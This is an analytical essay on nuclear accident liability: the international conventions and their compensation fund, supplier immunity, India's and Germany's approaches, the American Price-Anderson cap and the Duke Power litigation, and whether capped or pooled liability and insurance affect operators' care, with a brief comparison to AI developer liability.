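The 1963 Vienna Convention sets a minimum liability of $5 million but defines the dollar by the gold price of the time, $35 an ounce, so the minimum is the value of about 143,000 ounces of gold. The IAEA's experts valued that at about $93 million in June 2007. At $4,000 an ounce, it would be $571 million, which is more than the minimum in the protocol that governments later adopted to raise the 1963 figure.

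### The international fund

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation took effect in 2015 and had 11 members in 2021. Each member first makes at least 300 million SDRs available for accidents at its own plants. If claims exceed that amount, all the members contribute to a fund, in three steps:

1. Each country pays 300 SDRs for every megawatt of its reactors' heat output. A large reactor of 3,000 megawatts therefore adds 900,000 SDRs, or about $1.2 million at the 2020 rate.
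2. The members together pay another 10 percent of that total. They divide it according to their United Nations dues, so a rich country without reactors pays something. A country without reactors that pays the lowest rate of dues owes nothing.
3. A maximum applies to each country except the one where the accident happened. It is the country's percentage of the United Nations budget plus eight percentage points. The maximum rises gradually once the members' reactors reach 625,000 megawatts.

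For example, suppose the members' reactors produce 600,000 megawatts of heat in total. The first step raises 180 million SDRs and the second raises 18 million, for a total of 198 million. Suppose one country's reactors produce half of that heat, and the country pays 22 percent of the United Nations budget, which is 40 percent of what all the members pay. It would owe 90 million SDRs based on its reactors and 7.2 million based on its UN dues, or 97.2 million in total.

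Under the formula, this country's share is 97.2 million SDRs, or 49 percent of the total. It owes the full amount if the accident happens on its own territory. If the accident happens elsewhere, its contribution is capped at 30 percent of the total, or 59.4 million SDRs. The other members do not make up the missing 37.8 million, so the fund falls to about 160 million SDRs, or $220 million at the 2020 rate.

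The members would need about 909,000 megawatts of heat output to bring the fund to 300 million SDRs, even if no country reached its maximum contribution. Actual payments would also be lower if claims did not use up the whole fund. Countries set no money aside beforehand.

The treaty makes half the fund available to all victims and reserves the other half for people who suffered damage outside the country of the accident. This was a compromise between countries that wanted to reserve the whole fund for foreign victims and others that objected to any unequal treatment. If a country makes at least 600 million SDRs of its own available without discrimination, the reserved half becomes available to victims at home too.

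### Should suppliers be free of liability?

The case for legal channelling rests on three claims: it makes compensation simpler, it avoids duplicate insurance, and it persuades suppliers to take part.

The conventions' channelling makes compensation simpler, as American channelling does. But the law could protect the Swiss farmer equally well by making the operator pay first and then letting it recover money from a negligent supplier, such as the maker of a faulty valve. A long dispute between the two companies would not delay the farmer's compensation. The need for simple claims therefore justifies giving victims a single defendant, but not protecting suppliers from claims by the operator.

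The insurance argument supports suppliers' immunity. If an operator had €700 million of cover and its insurer could recover the whole sum from the valve maker, the valve maker would want €700 million of insurance as well. Insurers would have to set aside money twice for one accident, and electricity customers would probably pay both premiums. This was a serious problem when the world's insurers could barely cover the operators. It would matter less if the law let operators recover only a limited sum, such as €50 million, because suppliers could more easily insure against a claim of that size.

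The conventions let the operator recover from others only if a written contract expressly permits it or an individual caused the accident on purpose. In the second case, the operator can recover only from that individual, not from their employer. A grossly negligent supplier owes the operator nothing unless it agreed in advance to pay. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, suppliers are generally protected even from claims for damage to the plant itself.

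Critics object that this weakens a supplier's reason to be careful. Operators can inspect parts, choose reliable firms and demand contractual rights, but a supplier may know about defects that its customers cannot see. In 2016 the French company Areva disclosed that its forge at Le Creusot had kept irregular quality records for reactor parts for decades, and that some of the records appeared to have been falsified. No accident followed, but operators had installed the parts without noticing the problem. Suppliers still face regulators, lost orders and contract claims for faulty goods, but none of these makes a supplier pay in proportion to the harm that a hidden defect might do to the public.

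A 2007 law requires American nuclear suppliers to cover the country's payments to the international fund for accidents that Price-Anderson does not cover, mainly those abroad. Suppliers pay only after an accident, and a formula sets each one's share based on its risk. They must pay whether or not their products were to blame, but the law does not make them liable to victims.

### India's experiment with supplier liability

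India tested the claim that suppliers would stay away without immunity. Its 2010 nuclear liability law made operators strictly liable, but also let them recover money from suppliers whose defective equipment or substandard services caused an accident. Many Indians wanted this because of Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant part-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands in 1984. The company settled for $470 million, which critics thought was far too little.

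The amounts suppliers could owe operators seemed modest. The law limited the operator's liability to 15 billion rupees, now about $160 million, and rules issued in 2011 let contracts limit what the operator could recover from a supplier to that sum or the value of the contract, whichever was smaller. But suppliers also worried that another clause, which preserved remedies under other laws, might let victims sue them directly. The government said the clause would not allow this, but a court could have disagreed.

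American and French companies did not start building any reactors in India during the roughly fourteen years the law was in force, while Russia's state nuclear company began building four. This gives some support to the claim that private suppliers want immunity, since a state company can rely on its government in a way that Westinghouse cannot. The comparison is far from conclusive, because the American and French projects also had trouble over price and land, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 over projects in the United States.

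When India joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2016, its 2010 law still let nuclear operators recover compensation from suppliers for defective supplies, although the treaty's model rules allow recovery only under a contract or for deliberate harm. In December 2025 Parliament replaced that law with the SHANTI Act, which removed the right to recover for defective supplies but kept the two grounds in the treaty. The Act also opened nuclear power to private companies, so even a large increase in foreign orders would not prove that liability had been the obstacle.

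Austria, by contrast, has no nuclear power industry to protect, and its 1999 law lets victims sue suppliers as well as operators.

### Countries without a cap

The conventions permit liability caps but do not require them. The original Paris Convention set a maximum of 15 million SDRs, although countries could raise it. The 1963 Vienna Convention set no maximum, and the revised Paris Convention sets only a minimum. Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Japan make operators liable without limit.

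Germany removed its cap on operators' liability in 1985. Operators later had to show that they could pay €2.5 billion after an accident, more than three times the current Paris minimum. Insurance provided about €256 million of this. To cover the remaining amount, roughly €2.2 billion, the four power companies that controlled the plants signed a mutual guarantee in 2001. If an operator and its parent company could not pay, the others would contribute agreed shares.

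The guarantee resembled the American retrospective premium but did not split the cost equally among the owners. The company that had the accident would first have to use its own money and its parent company's. The other companies' guarantee would not cover damage above €2.5 billion, but the company that had the accident would still be liable for it with everything it had.

The IAEA's experts argue that unlimited liability could easily ruin an operator without adding much to what victims receive, since no insurer offers unlimited cover. How much it adds depends on the operator's assets. An electricity company with €20 billion of assets could pay much more than €2.5 billion, but a company that owns one damaged reactor might have almost nothing left. Removing the cap therefore gives victims a claim on whatever the company owns, but they can count only on the compulsory cover.

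German companies ran reactors under unlimited liability for almost forty years, until the last three closed in April 2023. This is good evidence that existing plants can keep running without a cap. It is weaker evidence about new plants, because construction of the last three began in 1982, before liability became unlimited.

### Chernobyl and the countries outside the treaties

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, but no nuclear liability convention bound the Soviet Union. Its government expressed regret but denied any international legal obligation to pay. Countries including Britain and Sweden considered claims, but none formally brought one. Governments instead used their own taxpayers' money to help people such as British sheep farmers, West German vegetable growers and Swedish reindeer herders.

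Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would not have helped Chernobyl's victims in West Germany, Britain and Sweden much. Those countries belonged to the Paris Convention, and nothing linked the two systems until the joint protocol of 1988. It was also unclear whether the Vienna Convention covered damage in countries outside it. Even if it did, victims in every affected country would have shared whatever sum Soviet law provided, and the treaty minimum was tiny compared with the damage.

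Chernobyl led to the joint protocol and later to the higher amounts, longer time limits and broader definition of damage. Some governments also wanted a treaty that would let countries claim directly from one another, but negotiators could not agree on one. The conventions still deal mainly with claims against operators and leave a country's own responsibility to general international law.

Joining the conventions is voluntary, and their coverage still has large gaps. In 2021 the 1963 Vienna Convention had 43 members, but only 15 countries had joined its stronger 1997 version. The Paris countries had less than a quarter of the world's 442 operating reactors. Britain already belongs to the Paris and Brussels conventions, and its government presented the Convention on Supplementary Compensation to Parliament in June 2025 (UK Government, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear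 Damage*, 2025). China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, had joined none of the conventions by then. Its Fangchenggang plant is about 50 kilometres from Vietnam, and a Vietnamese farmer whose crops it contaminated would have no treaty right to compensation.

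## Whether a cap on liability can be justified

The American liability cap limits the combined amount that everyone liable for an accident must pay. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that the insurance beneath it covers death, illness, property damage and the living expenses of evacuated families. Under the original Act, the cost of investigating claims and fighting lawsuits also counted towards the cap, which left less money for victims.

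People use the word "cap" for several different limits:

- A cap on the operator limits what the company running the plant must pay.
- A cap on the industry limits what all reactor owners must pay between them, which is about $16.3 billion in the United States.
- A cap on recovery limits what victims can collect from anybody, including the government. The $560 million limit of 1957 worked this way.
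- Bankruptcy sets a practical cap when a company's insurance and assets run out. Whipple and Okrent (1978) call this a de facto limit, and surveyed large technological systems for accidents that could exceed what the owners could pay.

In countries that belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, an operator's liability can be capped at €700 million while victims collect up to €1.5 billion, because governments pay the difference. In the United States, the industry's cap also limits what victims can recover unless Congress approves more money, because the Price-Anderson Act leaves them nobody else to sue.

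Suppose an accident does $25 billion of damage, and the company responsible has $500 million of insurance and $4 billion of other assets. What victims can collect depends on the rule:

| Rule | Most that victims can collect | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no industry pool | $4.5 billion | 18% |
| Liability capped at the company's insurance | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| The American pool with the American cap | $16.3 billion | 65% |
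| The American pool, with the company also liable for all it owns | About $20.3 billion | 81% |

Victims would recover much more money under the American rules than from a bankrupt company. But the extra money comes from the pool, and a country could keep the pool without capping the operator's liability, roughly as Germany did.

### The argument for a cap

The usual case for a cap has four premises:

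1. Without a cap, insurers will not cover reactors.
2. Without insurance, private companies will not build them.
3. The country is better off with nuclear power than without it.
4. Victims give up full damages but get surer payment in exchange.

Insurers need a limit on what they might have to pay, but they can write one into their policies. A driver can buy $1 million of liability cover even though a court might award $3 million, and German reactor owners bought about €256 million of cover while their liability was unlimited. Dobbins (2019), in *Promise, Peril, and Procedure*, suspects that the legal cap influences how much cover American insurers offer, so the amount they offer now is poor evidence of what they would offer without the cap.

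The premise is more convincing if it is about the companies. A utility with a $500 million policy would still owe $4.5 billion of a $5 billion judgment, and no insurer will sell it coverage for that amount.

Much of the evidence that companies would have stayed away concerns suppliers. When the Act was up for renewal in 1975, Ingersoll-Rand warned that without some limit on its liability, it would have to stop supplying key components. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made tiny reactor parts and believed it was the only source of them, said it would probably stop bidding. These firms risked everything they owned for a small amount of business. But legal channelling could have given them most of the protection they wanted without limiting what victims could collect.

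Utilities were less united. A vice president of Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, testified in 1976 that he would recommend going ahead without the Act, although he doubted that enough suppliers and investors would follow. Some other utilities had told the industry's trade association that they would keep ordering plants.

*Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) reports that critics also asked why the industry needed protection from accidents it described as almost impossible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 safety study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The average melt would do $400 million of property damage, so the expected damage was $20,000 a year for each reactor, a trivial amount for a reactor worth about half a billion dollars. Duke answered that its suppliers and investors did not share its confidence in the odds. A company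 may also reasonably fear a rare loss that would destroy it, even if the average cost is low, but people living near the plant could reasonably fear losing their homes for the same reason.

Even if nuclear power is worth having, victims should not necessarily have to help pay for it. A North Carolina court wrote of another hazardous trade that "Blasting operations are dangerous and should pay their own way". If customers will not pay enough for electricity to cover the harm that reactors do, perhaps the country should generate its electricity another way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes Price-Anderson as one of several implicit subsidies and asks for a more convincing defence of their cost.

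Supporters of a cap can reply that nuclear power has benefits its price does not reflect. For example, reactors emit almost no carbon, which benefits even people who never buy their electricity. This is a good argument for public support, which taxes can provide, but not for leaving a family downwind of an accident without compensation.

That leaves the claim that victims get something in return, which was the main issue when the cap reached the courts.

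### Why a federal judge struck the cap down

In the 1970s Duke was building the McGuire plant about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina, and the Catawba plant on the other side of the city. A group of people who lived or owned property nearby asked a federal court to declare the $560 million cap unconstitutional.

To challenge the cap, the residents first had to show that it was already injuring them. They argued that nobody would have built the plants without the Act, so the Act was responsible for the warmer lake water, the small routine releases of radiation and their fear of an accident. Their best evidence was the industry's testimony to Congress. Duke had told Congress that nuclear power needed the Act, but in court it argued that the residents had no standing to sue.

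In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McMillan (1977) sided with the residents and found a real possibility that damage would exceed the cap. In the worst accident in the Commission's study, property damage alone came to $14 billion, or 25 times the cap. The study estimated the odds of that accident at one in a billion per reactor per year, but the Environmental Protection Agency thought the study had understated the risk, perhaps by a factor of several hundred. McMillan declined to choose between the estimates. Courts had recently awarded more than $1 million for some individual deaths and injuries, so an accident that killed or badly hurt 1,000 people could exceed the cap even without property damage.

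Judge McMillan held that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. He wrote that the amount bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that a low limit weakened the incentive to be careful, and that the residents received little of value in exchange for their right to full damages.

The government and Duke compared the Act to workers' compensation, under which injured employees give up the right to sue their employer and receive set payments without proving fault. They also cited the Warsaw Convention, a treaty that limited what airlines owed to passengers. McMillan saw several differences:

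- An injured worker can know roughly what to expect, but a nuclear victim's payment depends on how many other people are hurt. If 10,000 people each lost $100,000, a $560 million fund could pay them $56,000 each. If 100,000 people had the same loss, they would get $5,600 each.
- An airline passenger can stay at home. Someone who lives near a reactor, or happens to be downwind of it, has no such choice.
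- Companies gave up little by agreeing to pay without proof of fault. North Carolina already applied strict liability to blasting and quarrying, and its courts would probably have done the same for reactors.
- Payment might not be prompt, because a court had to control it once it passed 15 percent of the cap.
- The cap applied even if the company had been grossly negligent or had caused the accident on purpose.

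The exchange benefited victims more in states that had not accepted strict liability, which Green found to be the majority in 1973.

McMillan also held that the cap denied people near the plants equal protection of the law. The whole country was supposed to benefit from nuclear power, but the uncompensated losses from an accident would fall on whoever lived in the contaminated area. A person injured in an ordinary electrical accident could sue the same power company for full damages.

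The judge thought Congress did not need to do this, because it could have made all reactor owners contribute to a pool or paid victims from the Treasury. Congress had created such a pool in 1975, but at first the owners' promised contributions only replaced government money and did not increase the total available to victims.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

In June 1978 the Supreme Court reversed McMillan's decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. No justice voted to strike down the cap, although three thought the Court should not have decided the case.

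The result depended heavily on the legal test. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, treated the Act as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts presume valid unless Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The residents had asked for a stricter test. Under the Court's test, they could not win by showing that a different law would have been fairer.

Burger wrote that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary because nobody could know whether $560 million would cover every possible accident. Congress had chosen $560 million as a starting point and had promised to consider further help. The Court also rejected the equal protection claim, holding that encouraging private nuclear power was reason enough to treat nuclear victims differently.

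The majority's best argument was that, without the Act, victims might never have collected full damages. McMillan had used full damages as the benchmark for the capped fund, but the Court compared the fund with what victims could expect from a utility or a parts maker whose money might soon run out. It also thought the waiver of defences was worth more than McMillan had allowed, because even under strict liability a company can sometimes escape by blaming a natural disaster or a saboteur, and victims may spend years arguing about it.

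This answers McMillan better for a small company than for Duke. A small firm that owned one reactor might have had little left after an accident, so its neighbours would have gained from a guaranteed $560 million. Duke was much larger, with other plants besides McGuire, which alone cost about $1 billion. An accident might have wrecked McGuire, and lenders might have had first claim on Duke's other assets, but the cap could still have denied neighbours compensation that the company was able to pay.

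*Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a legal commentary on the case, notes that victims might receive ten cents on the dollar or less if claims ran to many billions. The Court held that Congress could lawfully make this exchange, but that does not make it fair, since a rational law can still treat some people badly.

Dobbins argues that the decision is also outdated. The Court accepted that a new private industry needed the cap to get started, and Congress has not directly examined that assumption since. The industry is now mature, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened after the ruling.

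### How much depended on Congress's promise

In 1978, the Act provided that if damage exceeded the cap, Congress would take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate to protect the public from the consequences". The sentence did not mention compensation. According to *Judges as Statesmen*, the Act's history shows that Congress meant to pay victims something, but the law did not specify how much or how firm the commitment was.

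McMillan gave this promise almost no weight. He wrote that it would appeal to Mr. Micawber, the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up. In his view, the Constitution required a reasonably certain way of getting paid, and a future Congress might not be generous.

The Supreme Court relied heavily on the promise. It described the $560 million fund and the commitment to do more as together a fair and reasonable substitute for an uncertain lawsuit. Dobbins agrees that the promise was important to the Court's reasoning, but finds nothing in the opinion to suggest that the Court would order Congress to pay.

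The Court left a gap in its reasoning by relying on Congress's promise without settling whether Congress could refuse to cover damages above the cap. If Congress will always cover them, the cap limits only what the industry pays, and taxpayers pay the rest. Victims then lose little, and the dispute is over whether taxpayers should pay. If Congress may refuse, the cap limits what victims recover, and they may lose nearly everything.

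Congress has since strengthened the wording, but the Act still leaves unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise in court. Congress would be under great pressure to help after a disaster that forced a city to evacuate, but it might feel much less thirty years later, when the remaining victims were scattered cancer patients who could not prove what had made them ill.

### The neighbours who never agreed

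Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who writes about technological risk, objects that, without their consent, the cap takes away people's right to sue for most of their losses. She wants people near hazardous plants to be told of the risk and asked for their consent before anyone imposes it, as patients are before an operation, and to have a right to compensation for harm that nobody can avoid.

Raising the cap would not necessarily satisfy Shrader-Frechette. A Soviet estimate put the cost of Chernobyl at $283 billion to $358 billion. The American cap in 1990 was $7.2 billion, less than 3 percent of that, and she points out that a cap ten times higher would still have covered less than 30 percent.

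Reason's *Nuclear Questions, Unclear Answers* questions the legal side of her argument. It objects that equal protection usually means treating people alike when their circumstances are alike, and that she does not explain why her broader reading is better. Congress could say that nuclear accidents are different because ordinary insurance cannot cover them, but the victims' circumstances may be very similar. A family that loses its house to contamination is no better off than one that loses it to a fire started by a fallen power line.

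A stronger reply is that no society can ask everyone's permission before creating a risk. If each person living near a proposed dam, airport or chemical works could veto it, nobody would build one. Shrader-Frechette herself accepts that a technological society cannot forbid every increase in risk. People instead elect representatives to decide which risks are worth taking, and Congress has debated and renewed Price-Anderson several times. The residents also never had a guarantee of full payment, since a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little.

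This reply defends building the plant better than it defends the cap. A government can take a house to build a road even if the owner objects, but it must pay for the house, because the majority's right to choose the road does not include a right to make one family bear the cost. The Supreme Court avoided this comparison in *Duke Power* by declining to decide whether the cap was a constitutional taking from the residents.

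The case for caps is therefore strongest where someone else has a firm duty to pay for damage above the cap. If public money covers that damage, a cap can protect the operator from ruin without leaving its neighbours to bear the loss.

### Why neighbours cannot insure themselves

The cap would matter less if people could insure their homes against the losses it leaves unpaid, but standard household policies exclude nuclear damage, usually whatever the cause. McMillan found that residents near Duke's plants could not buy cover for nuclear damage from anyone, however low the odds of an accident.

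Insurers have a good reason for the exclusion, since one accident could bring claims from every house in a region at once. But the exclusion makes payment slower and less certain for families. After an ordinary fire caused by a careless neighbour, a household insurer pays the family and then tries to recover the money from the neighbour. After a nuclear accident, the family must claim against the plant's insurance and wait while a court decides how to divide whatever money is available.

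In the $25 billion accident described earlier, the American fund could pay 65 percent of each claim. A family whose $300,000 house became worthless because of contamination would receive $195,000. If the family had a $200,000 mortgage, it would lose all the savings it had put into the house and still owe the bank $5,000.

Health insurance has no such exclusion, so it may pay for treatment if a family member falls ill. The family can only hope that Congress, a state government or a charity helps with the uncompensated part of the loss on their house.

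Together, the two rules leave the family with a loss it can neither recover nor insure against. Either rule might be acceptable alone. Victims would have less need for their own insurance if they could recover everything from the plant's owner or the state, and they could protect themselves against the cap if they could buy insurance cheaply.

### Paying for harm and paying for risk

There are two ways to compensate people who live near a dangerous plant: paying for their losses after an accident, or paying them for bearing the risk, whether or not an accident happens.

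Suppose a family has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing a $200,000 home in an accident. A company that pays for harm owes nothing in a normal year and $200,000 after an accident. A company that pays for risk might owe $20 every year, which is the average loss, or more if the family dislikes the gamble. The family keeps this money if no accident happens. If one happens after forty years, the family will have received $800 for a $200,000 loss.

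Payment for risk therefore works poorly on its own, especially when the family cannot use the money to buy insurance. It works better as an addition to a capped fund. If the fund paid 65 percent of the loss, the family would bear the other $70,000, and an annual payment of $7 would cover the average cost of that share. The amount is small because the assumed risk is small. If the family knew the odds and was free to refuse, the payment would also partly answer the objection about consent.

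Price-Anderson money covers only legal liability from a nuclear accident or a precautionary evacuation, and the international conventions compensate only for damage and the cost of preventing it. Neither system compensates a family that lives beside a reactor for forty years without an accident, even if worry about the plant has made its house harder to sell.

Some money for hosting a plant comes from outside liability law. Since 1974 Japan has taxed electricity and used some of the revenue for grants to communities that host power plants, including nuclear ones. Towns have spent the grants on roads, schools and other public facilities. Towns receive the money without proving harm, and accepting it does not limit what residents can claim from the operator after an accident.

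A few American utilities have made similar local agreements. Shrader-Frechette describes research by the sociologist Elizabeth Peelle on two nuclear plants, in Tennessee and Washington State, and a coal plant in Wyoming. The companies negotiated with local people and agreed to reduce some hazards, monitor others and compensate the community with grants, loan guarantees or early tax payments. The plans cost each company between $125,000 and $900,000 a year.

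Critics call such payments bribes, and worry that people will trade their health for money. Shrader-Frechette replies that people sometimes make bad choices, but that those who bear a risk should still have a say in it. She would require the two sides to have roughly equal power, with public money to pay for the residents' experts and lawyers. Even then, a town council can accept a new school in exchange for the reactor on behalf of a family that doesn't want the reactor, and a village downwind may have had no part in the negotiations.

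## Whether capped and pooled liability makes operators less careful

A reactor's neighbours may object to a cap because it could make an accident more likely, as well as leave some of their losses unpaid. A company that will never owe more than a fixed sum has less reason to prevent damage above that sum. Pooling can also make a company less careful, because if it splits its bill with every other reactor owner, it pays for little of the damage its own mistakes cause. McMillan gave this moral hazard as one of his reasons for striking down the American cap. How much it matters depends on what the company could have paid without a cap.

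### When a cap makes no difference

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a plant with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Without a cap, an accident would cost the company its entire $10 billion, and victims could not collect the other $90 billion. A $10 billion cap therefore gives the company no less reason to be careful.

Other rules do change its behaviour. Imagine a safety measure that would halve the chance of the accident, preventing an average of $50 million of damage a year. The company gains financially from the measure only if it costs less than the company itself would save:

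| Rule | Company's own loss in the accident | What halving the risk saves the company each year |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Cap of $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Cap of $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 million |
| Cap of $10 billion, split equally among 50 companies | $0.2 billion | $0.1 million |
| No cap, plus a compulsory $20 billion insurance policy | $10 billion | Up to $15 million |

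A measure that costs $3 million a year would be worth buying with no cap or with the $10 billion cap, but not with the lower cap or the shared bill. A measure that costs $12 million would be worth buying only with the insurance.

Insurance helps here because the premium makes the company pay for damage it could not have covered itself. A fair price for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million a year, and halving the risk would reduce that to $10 million. It would also make the company less likely to lose its own $10 billion, which the accident would still wipe out. But the premium falls only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Otherwise, the saving drops back to $5 million a year, which comes from the lower risk to the company's own money. The company would then have almost nothing to lose in a smaller accident that the policy covered in full.

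Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies the same reasoning to AI. If a system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. In 2024 Trout used this argument to defend a cap on AI developers' liability. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a law can improve matters by setting the cap well above what they could afford and requiring them to insure against the liability. Trout doubted that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought it would mainly make them reduce their activity.

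The $10 billion in the example has to count everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy, including future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which those profits strongly affect how careful a company is. A profitable company whose main financial risk is a ruinous accident may be very careful, because an accident would end its future profits. A company that is already close to running out of money may cut its spending on safety, because that spending makes bankruptcy more likely even without an accident.

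The cap also has to rise as the company grows. If the company grows to $50 billion while the cap stays at $10 billion, the cap removes four-fifths of what the company could otherwise lose.

### When a cap or a shared bill weakens care

The American cap can protect a large reactor owner from far more liability than bankruptcy would. In the $10 billion accident described earlier, the owner of a single reactor owes $100 million beyond the insurance, the same as the owner of any other reactor, even if its own mistake caused the accident. Each further dollar of damage costs it about one cent. Without the pool, an owner with $20 billion of other assets could have paid the whole $9.5 billion beyond the insurance itself.

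A pool does not have to make operators less careful. Under the German guarantee, the company responsible paid first, so it still had a great deal to lose even though victims could also be paid from the pool.

An equal levy does give each owner a reason to worry about the others. In the table, if one of the 50 companies halves its risk, the other 49 together save $4.9 million a year, so they could gain by inspecting that company, advising it or putting pressure on its managers. Trout notes that American owners did not do this effectively after Congress created the levy in 1975, and organised themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That is some evidence against relying on a levy, but the test was short and the stakes were low, since the levy was then only $5 million per reactor.

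Companies may also take less care because they expect the government to help, whatever the law provides. Cohen (1979) analysed Price-Anderson as a form of federal disaster relief, using a model to assess compensation programmes for moral hazard and fairness. Removing the cap would not remove this problem if Congress would rescue the victims or the industry anyway.

Even when their liability is capped, reactor owners have a strong reason to be careful, because a meltdown destroys their own plant. At Three Mile Island the cleanup cost far more than the liability claims, and even an owner who cared nothing about the public would want to avoid that bill. The cap is more likely to weaken precautions that protect only the neighbours, such as equipment that filters radioactive gas after the fuel has melted. Regulators can require those precautions, which makes it harder to tell what liability contributes.

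### How insurers and reactor owners police safety

ANI, the American insurance pool, employs nuclear engineers and radiation protection specialists. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they inspect plants, recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful, and gather information for setting premiums. ANI's *Engineering* adds that they review unusual events and planned changes at reactors, and write technical guidance for owners. These inspections are separate from the government's, but ANI keeps in touch with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid duplicating work.

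ANI adjusts each premium by an engineering rating based on the inspections, but the premium alone is a weak incentive to be careful. If a bad rating doubled the average premium for a site with one reactor, the owner would pay another $1.1 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor sells about that much electricity in a day at $45 a megawatt-hour. ANI's advice may still be useful, and an owner would have trouble operating if ANI refused to insure the reactor.

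After Three Mile Island, the owners created two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, collects good practices, and gives each owner a report card and recommendations. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), founded in 1980, is a mutual insurer that covers damage to its members' own plants and some of the income they lose while a plant is shut. The Commission required owners to carry insurance for cleaning up their sites because it worried that they could not otherwise afford the cleanup, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*.

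An owner must belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, which uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to insure and what to charge. NEIL's cover creates some moral hazard, because it pays for the damage that an owner would otherwise fear most. But its members own the insurer, so they all lose money when one of them is careless. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* describes NEIL's aim as being able to pay for two losses at the full policy limit while promoting safe practices.

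Nuclear plant owners had realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, called his book *Hostages of Each Other*. Trout recounts from the book that INPO relied mainly on peer pressure, which could be severe. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

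Owners can also protect a shared reputation by keeping quiet about problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose damaging information about both companies. Trout reports that other nuclear utilities pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. This peer pressure kept safety information from the public.

### How much of the improvement came from insurance

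Trout considers the American industry an unusually successful example of self-regulation. Insurance's contribution is much harder to judge, because several things changed at once. After 1979 the owners set up INPO and NEIL, the government tightened regulation, and every utility had seen what a meltdown could do to its own property.

ANI's descriptions of its work show that it inspects plants and that the inspections affect premiums. Their effect on safety is hard to isolate, because the law requires every large reactor to have cover and the Commission inspects them all too. ANI was already insuring reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so its supervision alone was not enough to prevent it. Trout accepts that sceptics have a point here, but notes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI.

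Rees gives good evidence that owners put real pressure on each other, but we cannot separate that pressure from regulation in his account. INPO's most dramatic success depended partly on telling the regulator. In a later article, Rees and Neil Gunningham argued that the threat of stricter rules is crucial to sustaining this kind of self-regulation. The owners also feared for their reputation and their licences, so their behaviour does not show that a shared liability bill would have made them police each other.

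*Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (Gudgel, 2022) compares nuclear power, environmental pollution and cybersecurity in health care, and concludes that insurance can improve safety in emerging technologies. It includes a database of more than 5,600 breaches at health-care organisations between 2005 and 2021, but these data are not evidence about reactors. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) follows the nuclear case through the passage and renewals of Price-Anderson.

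Case studies like these can trace how an insurer's inspection leads to a change at a plant, but they can't show what the owner would have done if only the Commission had inspected it, or if the owner had worried only about its own reactor. Comparing American plants with German ones, which had unlimited liability from 1985, would not show whether capped liability makes operators less careful either, because the two countries had different regulators and reactors, and serious accidents are too rare for their rates to be compared.

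American owners have therefore run their plants under a liability cap while supervising each other closely. This is good evidence that a cap need not make operators reckless, but it does little to show that the cap, the levy or the liability insurance made the plants safer.

### Trout's account of when insurance reduces harm

Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurers sometimes make their customers safer and sometimes make them less safe. Insurers can make a company more careful by inspecting it, basing its premiums on its risk, requiring precautions or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

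The framework starts with how careful the company would be without insurance. If it already took every worthwhile precaution, an insurer could only make things worse. Trout lists several reasons why it might not:

- It could not pay for all the harm, or expects the government to help.
- It is racing its competitors, and safety research would cost a lot now while benefiting them too.
- One careless rival could ruin the reputation of the whole industry.
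- Its managers will have moved on before a rare disaster happens, or simply do not believe that it will.

These problems are worst for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers injured by a product can switch to a competitor, so the company has a reason to fix the product even without much pressure from the courts.

Trout then asks whether insurers can do anything about it. They pay more attention to a few large customers than to thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get much more scrutiny. A specialised insurer also knows the technology better. If it has no competitors, it can spend money on making customers safer without losing them to an insurer that offers a lower price. Mutual insurers have done particularly well because their customers share the savings.

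Strict liability also gives insurers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, because they pay for the harm whether or not their customer was at fault. When victims must prove fault, an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence of carelessness. Courts also often judge fault by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer that nobody raised the standard.

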